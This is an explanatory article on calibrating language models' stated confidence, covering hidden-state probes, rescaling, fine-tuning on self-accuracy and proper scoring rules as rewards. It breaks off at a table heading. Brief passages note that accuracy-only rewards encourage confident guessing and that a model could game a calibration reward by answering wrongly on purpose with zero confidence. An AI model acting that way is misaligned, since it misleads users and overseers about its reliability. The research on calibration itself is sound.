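*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Eternis made this model by training the open model Qwen3-8B to predict news events. A typical question asks where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes retrieved news articles. The model reasons at length, then writes a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct. Across a wide range of sampling temperatures, about 37% of its answers were correct, while the probabilities it gave averaged about 50%.

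Sarfati and colleagues built probes that read the hidden states of many tokens, and compared three ways of condensing those states into a fixed set of numbers: a plain average, a weighted average with learned weights, and a covariance summary, which records how strongly pairs of learned features occur together across the text. They fitted each kind of probe at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning. The probes with learned weights discriminated well but were overconfident. The covariance probes discriminated equally well and were much better calibrated, so they chose one at layer 21 that reads the text up to the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen it using the same test questions as their main results, which may slightly inflate those results.

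The test used 302 questions with ten rollouts (complete runs of reasoning and answer) each, or 3,020 in total. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, apparently 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence, so the stated confidence may have been slightly better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on two unmodified general models from the GLM family.

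| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated confidence is much better than that of the GLM models, possibly because it was trained with a calibration reward. Sarfati and colleagues say only that its training was based on RLVR and do not specify the reward. According to the prompts in the dataset, a Brier-type rule will score the stated probability, which would fit a calibration reward. But in their conclusion they propose training against such rewards as a next step, which suggests that the forecaster was not trained with one. It is therefore unclear whether the result shows a probe beating a model trained for calibration.

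### What rescaling could have done

Since both scores rank the forecasts about equally well, most of the probe's advantage must come from better calibration, which rescaling the stated confidence could also improve. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above it, where forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot move 0.75 below 0.5. Platt scaling can match both observed rates, with $a \approx 0.73$ and $b \approx -1.04$, but it would also lower a stated 0.3, which was about right, to 0.16. Isotonic regression could leave the low values unchanged and lower the high ones, and it could have been fitted on the graded answers that trained the probe. On new questions of the same kind, it would probably have closed much of the gap in ECE, but Sarfati and colleagues report no such comparison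 for the forecasts.

They do report one for mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with a published method that rewards calibrated confidence separately from correct answers, fitted a probe on ordinary problems and tested it on 580 rollouts from harder competitions. The probe ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities, but stated confidence after isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. With the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did best on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for rescaled token probabilities.

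The probe and the stated confidence could make mistakes on different forecasts despite their equal AUROC, in which case a combination would beat both. The equality also didn't hold on news questions from another source, Al Jazeera, where the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587. Rescaling can't restore the lost ranking. The probe's ECE was only slightly lower there (0.140 against 0.178), and its calibration was about three times worse than on the main test.

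For the GLM models, the probe's higher AUROC reflects information that rescaling could not have added, although some of it may come from leakage. The probe was meant to receive the reasoning without the final answer, but the reasoning often contained a draft of the answer or the probability. On the 423 clean rollouts of GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On 1,747 clean rollouts of GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was 0.110 (confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149).

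### A second predictor

A model that states 0.93 confidence in forecasts that come true 70% of the time will keep doing so after a developer attaches a probe to it. The probe gives a better-calibrated number, but it is a separate predictor trained on labels that the model was not given, so its calibration does not make the model's own statements honest.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude from the probe that the model's overconfidence "is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This seems too strong for the forecaster. Its stated confidence already separated right from wrong as well as the probe did, but was at the wrong level, and the probe learned the right level from the labels. Fitting the probe to those labels would have calibrated it even if the model had no calibrated estimate of its own.

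A better argument for probes is that they show what information the hidden states hold. A linear probe can do little computation, and probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. When a probe separates correct from incorrect answers clearly better than the stated confidence does, as on GLM-4.5-Air, the hidden states must contain information about correctness that is missing from the stated confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the best probes on five open models beat the confidence the models stated after answering by 0.10 in AUROC on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics.

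That information may be about the question rather than the model's knowledge of the answer. Probes given only the forecaster's prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe assigns the same probability to all ten rollouts of a question, so it can only separate easier questions from harder ones, yet the chosen probe, which is also given the reasoning, did no better. Kapoor and colleagues found that a classifier on general-purpose sentence embeddings, computed without the model's hidden states, did about as well as the frozen probe. They also trained a LoRA classifier on data that kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. This classifier matched the frozen probe but did much worse than the one trained on the real answers. The latter had evidently learned something about whether an answer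 fits its question, but this need not be self-knowledge, since Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

Kadavath and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. They trained P(IK) on two models with the same architecture but different training data, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. General difficulty alone cannot explain why each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right.

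The forecaster's probe partly tracks the model's own forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time and, in a separate test, added a misleading one. Across 1,792 of these changes, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the forecast by more than 0.05, but the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The probe's estimate and the forecast still moved in the same direction in 78.5% of those cases. The probe and the stated number appear to respond to much of the same evidence, but only an intervention, such as steering the hidden state, could show whether the model computes its stated number from the information the probe uses.

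The source of a confidence score may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to trust. Kapoor and colleagues had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with answers and confidence scores from Mistral 7B. People agreed with the model more often when a calibrated score was high, and they mostly ignored random scores. The calibrated scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy. But a separate classifier has to run alongside the model wherever people use the model, and a probe requires access to hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to state the probe's estimate as its own probability, but note that this might degrade the internal signal that the probe reads.

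## Fine-tuning a model on its own accuracy

Developers can also train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. They take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one several times, at a sampling temperature high enough for its answers to vary. If 8 of 10 answers are right, the training example consists of the question, one of the model's answers and the text "Confidence: 80%". Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand such examples makes the model more likely to write these numbers. Developers need the repeated sampling only to build the training set. The trained model writes an answer and a confidence in one pass, without a second classifier or access to its hidden states.

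Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on a question. If the true rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, or about 0.16. A hundred samples reduce this to 0.05 but take ten times as much compute.

### Nine wrong answers out of ten

The success rate on a question is one possible training target among others. Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. Suppose also that the model gets 60% of all questions about capitals right, and that across the training set, when nine of ten samples agree, the common answer is right 70% of the time.

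| Target | How the developer computes it | Label for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by question type | Share of right answers to all questions about capitals | 0.6 |
| Accuracy per question | Share of right answers among the ten samples | 0.1 |
| Agreement among samples | Share of the ten samples that give the most common answer | 0.9 |
| Corrected agreement | Accuracy of the common answer on all questions with the same agreement | 0.7 |

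A model fine-tuned to state its average accuracy on each type of question learns to give the same confidence for every question of that type. If it answers 60% of capital-city questions correctly, it learns to write 0.6 after "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, but also after "Paris" for the capital of France, which it may never get wrong.

Labeling each question with the model's accuracy on it gives the wrong answer "Sydney" an appropriately low confidence. But the model must either memorize this label or learn to distinguish the question from those it consistently gets right. The label also describes the model's accuracy on the question, not the correctness of a particular answer, so if the developer attached it to the one correct sample, the model would learn to write 0.1 after "Canberra".

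Training on agreement teaches the model to write 0.9 after the wrong answer "Sydney". Agreement is the right target for faithful confidence, the standard that *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposes. A developer can compute agreement without knowing any correct answers, but because it doesn't depend on them, the model can't learn from it that "Sydney" is doubtful.

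The corrected agreement is 0.7, which is still much too high for "Sydney" but equals the average accuracy on questions with nine matching samples. The correction works like isotonic regression on a stated confidence, except that the developer applies it to the labels before training.

### From arithmetic to open questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 using its accuracy on each type of question as the confidence label. They divided 21 kinds of arithmetic task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written. For each sub-task that involved addition or subtraction, they recorded GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and labelled all 100 with the share it got right, which gave about 10,000 training examples. They recognized that some labels would be poor. For example, "10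 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

Two other sets of questions tested transfer. The first, Multi-answer, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these tasks, against 21% on the training tasks. The second, Multiply-divide, has questions with one right answer each and is somewhat harder than the training set. The calibration gap in the table is a variant of ECE with the same number of answers in each bin.

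| Source of confidence | Brier, Multi-answer | Gap, Multi-answer | Brier, Multiply-divide | Gap, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Best constant from the training set | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

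On Multi-answer, the written numbers were clearly the best, although they were too low for these easier questions. On Multiply-divide, they were no better than a constant confidence, and the untrained token probabilities were much better. Using five words instead of numbers improved the Brier score on Multiply-divide (to 0.127) but worsened it on Multi-answer (to 0.290).

The labels also limited how long training helped. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both are labelled 0.5. A model that wrote 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, yet training would penalize it. After about 2,700 examples, the fit to the labels kept improving while the Brier score on individual training answers levelled off or got worse, so Lin and colleagues stopped there.

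Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, looked for prompts that would get calibrated confidence from models after RLHF without further training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, judge that such prompts have had limited effect. Stated confidence may still have improved without calibration training, because models that reason at length before answering seem to state it more accurately. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six of these models on six datasets and found them generally better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

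In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced labels for groups of questions with a label for each question. They also trained the model to write a rationale for its confidence, and added reinforcement learning after the supervised training. According to Li and colleagues, the training data required 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions, or nine million in all. Li and colleagues describe the supervised label as consistency across responses, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe it as an empirical correctness rate. For the question about Australia, consistency would be 0.9 and the correctness rate 0.1.

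### A Brier loss on the confidence tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning treats a stated confidence as text. If the label is 80%, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "80", so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on "79" or on "5".

Having the model write its most probable number can undo the benefit of a good label. For example, a model might always give the same answers to a hundred questions and get eighty right. If each answer is labeled with the model's accuracy on that question, eighty are labeled 100% and twenty 0%. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it minimizes the ordinary loss by giving "100" a probability of 0.8 and "0" a probability of 0.2. Its most probable number is then 100, so it states 100% confidence on every question.

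ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids this with a different loss. The model answers a question once, and a grader marks the answer right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model gives to writing the number $i$, where $i$ runs from 0 to 100 and the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is the Brier penalty for each number, averaged over what the model might write:

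$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Li and colleagues prove that this is a proper scoring rule for written confidence. If the answer is right with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(\frac{i}{100} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

Only the first term depends on the confidence, and it is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest to $\eta$. The model that is right on eighty of a hundred questions has an average loss of 0.2 if it always writes 100% and 0.16 if it always writes 80%. A loss of 0.16 is the minimum if the model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

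Training needs only one graded answer per question, because the results are averaged over the many questions that the model treats as similar. If the question is Australia's capital, the loss pushes the model's confidence towards 0% when it answers "Sydney" and towards 100% when it answers "Canberra". Unlike training on accuracy by question type, training on whether each answer is correct rewards the model for separating right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task.

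Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets, which cover school mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. They also reran SaySelf's training on the same three models. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, SaySelf | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, SaySelf | AUROC, ConfTuner |
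|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.681 |

ConfTuner improved both measures on all three models, while SaySelf did little for Llama or Qwen. However, SaySelf may work better than it did in this reimplementation by a rival team. ConfTuner's gains also varied a lot. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen. The proof covers the best possible outcome of training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that actual training may fall short.

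The gains carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Models trained on percentages also ranked their answers better than before training when prompted for "high", "medium" or "low". When prompted to express its uncertainty in its own words, Llama used hedges such as "I'm fairly certain". GPT-4o converted these hedges into percentages, which separated right from wrong answers about as well as the percentages Llama wrote itself (an AUROC of 0.682 against 0.674) but had a higher ECE.

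### Transfer to new subjects

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used corrected agreement to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro (expert multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. For each question, they sampled ten answers and trained on the most common one. They labelled it with the accuracy observed at that level of agreement, plus random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction. On MMLU-Pro, for example, an agreement of 0.8 might correspond to a label of only 0.35. The noise had no measurable effect on calibration or discrimination, but it increased the number of different confidence values GPT-4.1-mini used on TriviaQA from 12 to 81.

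The table shows the results of training on all three datasets together. The last three rows show results on datasets not used in training, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test set | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | ECE, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, Llama-3.1-70B | ECE, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 |
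| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |

On the familiar datasets, the confidence that the fine-tuned model wrote in a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as agreement among ten samples from the original model, and on TriviaQA it did better. The original GPT-4.1-mini's agreement scores had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 on the three test sets. For GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on these datasets, so the better separation did not come from better answers.

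The gains were smaller on new subjects, and both models' calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The choice of training questions may explain this. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, since these would have dominated the data. The remaining questions were harder, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 31% on them, compared with 54% on the full dataset. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 80%, so a model that had learned low confidence from hard questions could easily be underconfident there, as GPT-3 was on Multi-answer.

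Training on a single dataset transferred less reliably. After training on TriviaQA alone, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%.

### Transfer from rating to comparing

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model has one internal estimate of its certainty and training teaches it to express that estimate, then learning to rate single answers should also make it better at comparing questions.

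For training on comparisons, the correct choice was the question with the higher agreement. One test score measured how often the model chose that question. A second used only pairs in which the model got one question right and one wrong, and measured how often it chose the one it got right. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both. On familiar datasets, GPT-4.1-mini improved by 0.12 on the first score and 0.05 on the second. On new datasets, it improved by 0.07 and 0.05.

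Neither kind of training helped with the other task. On the new datasets, training GPT-4.1-mini only to rate answers made it slightly worse (by 0.02) at choosing the question with higher agreement and no better at choosing the one it got right. Training it only on comparisons left its ECE on single answers unchanged and lowered its AUROC by 0.02. The results for Llama were broadly similar.

Training on both tasks together gave better ratings than training on ratings alone. On the new datasets, AUROC rose by a further 0.03 for each model, and ECE fell by 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.03 for Llama. Joint training also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons of questions, raising its agreement score from 0.67 to 0.73, but it lowered Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.66.

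Steyvers and colleagues infer that a model learns rating and comparing as separate skills that don't draw on the same signal. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training only gave the model access to a certainty it already had. But the tasks also differ in what the model can use, because it rates an answer after writing it and chooses between two questions before answering either. A model that had learned to judge answers it had already written would have nothing to judge in the second task.

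### With and without the correction

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement to find out what the correction contributes. The table shows the results of training and testing on the same dataset.

| Dataset | AUROC, raw | AUROC, corrected | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

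Discrimination was about the same with either target, because the correction shifts the labels' values but barely changes their order. ECE differed because raw agreement is overconfident. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement scores on the full MMLU-Pro dataset had an ECE of 0.29, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. A model trained on raw agreement learns to report this overconfidence.

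Nearly all the discrimination therefore came from a target that doesn't use the answer key. The answer key served to set the right level of confidence, much as it does when a developer fits a rescaling curve. The raw labels are the better choice for faithful confidence, though with an ECE of 0.31, and the corrected labels are better for knowing how often the model is right.

### Has the model only learned success rates by topic?

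A fine-tuned model can have a low ECE even if it has learned only its success rate in each subject. Training GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K alone lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.41 to 0.10, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.71. The model became less confident overall, which brought its confidence closer to its accuracy on TriviaQA, but it became slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

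Lin and colleagues cannot rule out the objection on the training tasks, where the labels are success rates by topic, so they rely on transfer to new tasks. They fitted a logistic regression to the same labels using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did clearly worse than the version of GPT-3 that wrote its confidence in words on Multiply-divide (a Brier score of 0.177 against 0.127), but barely worse on Multi-answer (0.297 against 0.290). They also found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning, which suggests that it already had features that relate to its accuracy. Those features could still describe how hard a type of question is. Lin and colleagues also point out that a model could be calibrated without being honest, by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share, though they think this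 unlikely for a model calibrated on diverse questions.

Labels for each question, together with AUROC measured within a dataset, give stronger evidence. GPT-4.1-mini could not have reached its AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K by stating the same success rate for every question. Its AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro is weaker evidence, because that dataset covers 14 subjects and the score could come partly from differences between them. The correction may also have reintroduced topic success rates into the labels, since Steyvers and colleagues apparently computed it separately for each dataset. An agreement of 0.8 could then receive different labels in trivia and mathematics.

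ConfTuner's transfer to mathematics is harder to explain by topic, because learning its success rates on different kinds of factual question would not help a model rank mathematical problems by how likely it is to solve them. Training on factual questions from HotpotQA alone raised Llama's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.50 to 0.70 and Ministral's from 0.51 to 0.67.

None of these results rules out a subtler version of the objection, that the model judges how hard each question looks. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and a reader can often see which ones are long. Steyvers and colleagues' training data gives each question one answer and one confidence, so it cannot teach the model to tell apart right and wrong answers to the same question. ConfTuner's labels depend on the particular answer, so they could teach this, but its training set has only one answer per question, and its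 AUROC is calculated across different questions. A test would need several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, or an outside predictor trained on the same labels.

Li and colleagues came close to running the second test when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, while GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers had an ECE of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.595. Llama was trained on graded answers and GPT-4o was not, so the comparison doesn't show what GPT-4o could have learned to report with the same training. But the training made Llama's ratings better than GPT-4o's own on both measures, even though Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state.

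## Proper scoring rules as a training reward

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to choose a target confidence for every example, but reinforcement learning does not. The model writes an answer and a confidence, a grader marks the answer, and a formula turns the confidence and the mark into a reward. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For the model to learn the right confidence, the formula has to give that confidence the highest average reward, which the usual reward formulas don't do.

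RLVR's reward of 1 or 0 depends only on whether the answer is correct, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence in it. The reward also encourages guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different dates for a researcher's birthday, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a small expected reward, while "I don't know" gets nothing. According to OpenAI, most evaluations of language models encourage guessing too.

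Kalai and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Nature* in 2026, which Tan and colleagues describe as a quiz. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. The earlier test in which Ghosh and colleagues charged 2 points for a wrong answer had a threshold of two thirds. The rule makes it worthwhile to abstain, but the model's choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below $t$.

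RLHF has a different problem, because its reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that standard reward models favour answers with high stated confidence, according to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025). Training against such a reward model can teach a language model to sound certain. Leng and colleagues proposed two modified training methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, meant to reward confidence only when it matches correctness.

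### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Let $S(q, y)$ be the reward for stating confidence $q$ when the outcome is $y$, with $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one. The rule $S$ is proper if, for every true probability $p$, the expected reward

$$p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

is at its highest when $q = p$. It is strictly proper if every other $q$ earns less. RLVR's reward is proper only in the weak sense, because every $q$ earns the same and the true probability ties with all the others.

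As a reward, the Brier score takes a minus sign, so $S(q,y) = -(q-y)^2$. Its expected value is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The first is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when $q = p$. Its derivative with respect to $q$, $2(p-q)$, is positive when $q < p$ and negative when $q > p$, so a small step towards $p$ always raises the expected reward.

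Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected reward would be $-p + (2p-1)q$, which is linear in $q$. At $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 would earn $-0.42$ on average and stating 1 would earn $-0.30$, so the model would learn to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

Two other strictly proper rules are the logarithmic and the spherical. The logarithmic reward is $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. The spherical reward is

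$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$$

for a right or a wrong answer. Its expected value depends on the direction of the vector $(q, 1-q)$ and is highest when that vector points the same way as $(p, 1-p)$.

The table gives the Brier and logarithmic rewards for a model that is right with probability 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Brier, expected | Log, right | Log, wrong | Log, expected |
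|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.29 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

Both rules give the highest expected reward for stating 0.7, but the logarithmic rule punishes overconfidence much more heavily. Stating 0.99 instead lowers the expected reward by 0.08 under the Brier rule and 0.78 under the logarithmic rule, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.04 and 0.08 respectively. The loss from stating 0.99 is therefore about twice the loss from stating 0.5 under the Brier rule, and more than nine times under the logarithmic rule. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1. The spherical rule is also bounded, with expected rewards of 0.707 for stating 0.5, 0.762 for 0.7 and 0.703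 for 0.99.

A severe penalty for confident errors corrects them quickly, but it also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong because of its spelling, a model that stated 0.99 loses 4.61 points under the logarithmic rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic score to the log loss so that a few mislabelled examples don't dominate training. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) also trains on the sum of log loss and Brier score. Both papers concern typed decision models, which output a probability for each listed option instead of writing text.

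The quiz from Kalai and colleagues leads to scoring rules as well. A model that states confidence $c$ should answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up its points over all thresholds, with a weight $w(t)$ for each, gives

$$\int_0^c w(t)\,dt \quad \text{for a right answer,} \qquad -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt \quad \text{for a wrong one.}$$

Tan and colleagues prove that the resulting reward is strictly proper if the weights are positive and the integrals are finite. Equal weights give a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ give $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the Brier reward plus one point for being right. Damani and colleagues use this combination to train answers and confidence together.

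### Rewarding the probabilities themselves

A scoring rule can also train the probabilities that a model assigns to a list of options, without any written confidence. Antunes and colleagues describe one such reward, used in eve-rlcd, a small open decision model by Anthony Maio. The model gives each option $a$ a probability $p_a$ and samples one option from these probabilities. If it picks option $a$, the reward is $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right choice with probability 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3, and a wrong choice with probability 0.3 gets −0.3.

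REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, multiplies the reward by the gradient of $\log p_a$ and changes the model's weights in that direction. It treats the reward as a fixed number, even though $p_a$ appears in it. Because $p_a \nabla \log p_a = \nabla p_a$, the average change is

$$\sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a$$

The Brier score over all the options is $B = \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2$, and its gradient is $2\sum_a (p_a - c_a)\,\nabla p_a$. The average change is therefore $-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla B$, which is gradient descent on the Brier score. Suppose a model can't tell a hundred requests apart, and the first of two options is right for seventy of them. Training settles when the model gives the first option a probability of 0.7, because the changes then cancel out.

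The reward is held fixed when computing the gradient because training would settle on the wrong value if the gradient also passed through the $p_a$ in the reward. For example, with two options and a true probability of 0.9, it would settle at 0.7.

With a reward of $c_a$ alone, as in RLVR, the average change is $\sum_a c_a \nabla p_a$. Over the same hundred requests, this keeps pushing the first option's probability towards 1, because choosing it every time earns the most reward. Antunes and colleagues therefore expect such training to make a model overconfident. Damani and colleagues give another reason why the answer tokens of their RLVR model had such high probabilities. The model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so the tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer.

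Sampling is necessary if the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. In the running example in *Narrow Decision Models*, a legal office sends each court communication to one of its units. If it chooses the wrong unit, the office learns of the mistake but not which unit was right. When the right option is known, the developer can minimize the Brier score directly, as Antunes and colleagues do. This leads to the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

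The same relationship holds for written confidence. ConfTuner's loss averages the Brier penalty over every number the model might write, while reinforcement learning samples one number and scores it. The two methods have the same expected gradient for the confidence, so reinforcement learning adds little if the model writes a short answer and then a number. It can help more when the model reasons at length first, because the reward can also change the reasoning that leads to the number.

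### Training only the stated confidence

SaySelf (2024) was an early method to use a proper scoring rule as a training reward, basing the reward in its reinforcement learning stage on the Brier score. Tan and colleagues group it with *Rewarding Doubt* and ConfTuner as methods that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues reward calibration alone, using the logarithmic rule. Their main model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the main training set is TriviaQA. The model answers a question and then rates its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10 to get $q$. Since $\log 0$ is undefined, they clip the confidence to

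$$\tilde q = \min(\max(q,\ 0.001),\ 0.999)$$

and use $\log \tilde q$ as the reward for a right answer and $\log(1-\tilde q)$ for a wrong one. They rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, and a response in the wrong format gets −3.

The limited choice of numbers makes the rule slightly favor lower confidence at the top of the scale. Writing 10 instead of 9 raises the reward a little if the answer is right but lowers it a lot if the answer is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds 97.8%. Under the Brier rule, the threshold would be 95%.

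The model generates its answer first. Training then treats that answer as fixed and applies the reward only to the confidence tokens. If the reward also shaped the answers, a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and updates the model through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A run takes seven days on one graphics processor.

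The table shows results on TriviaQA. LACIE trains a model on how a simulated listener interprets its expressions of confidence. The LACIE scores come from the original paper.

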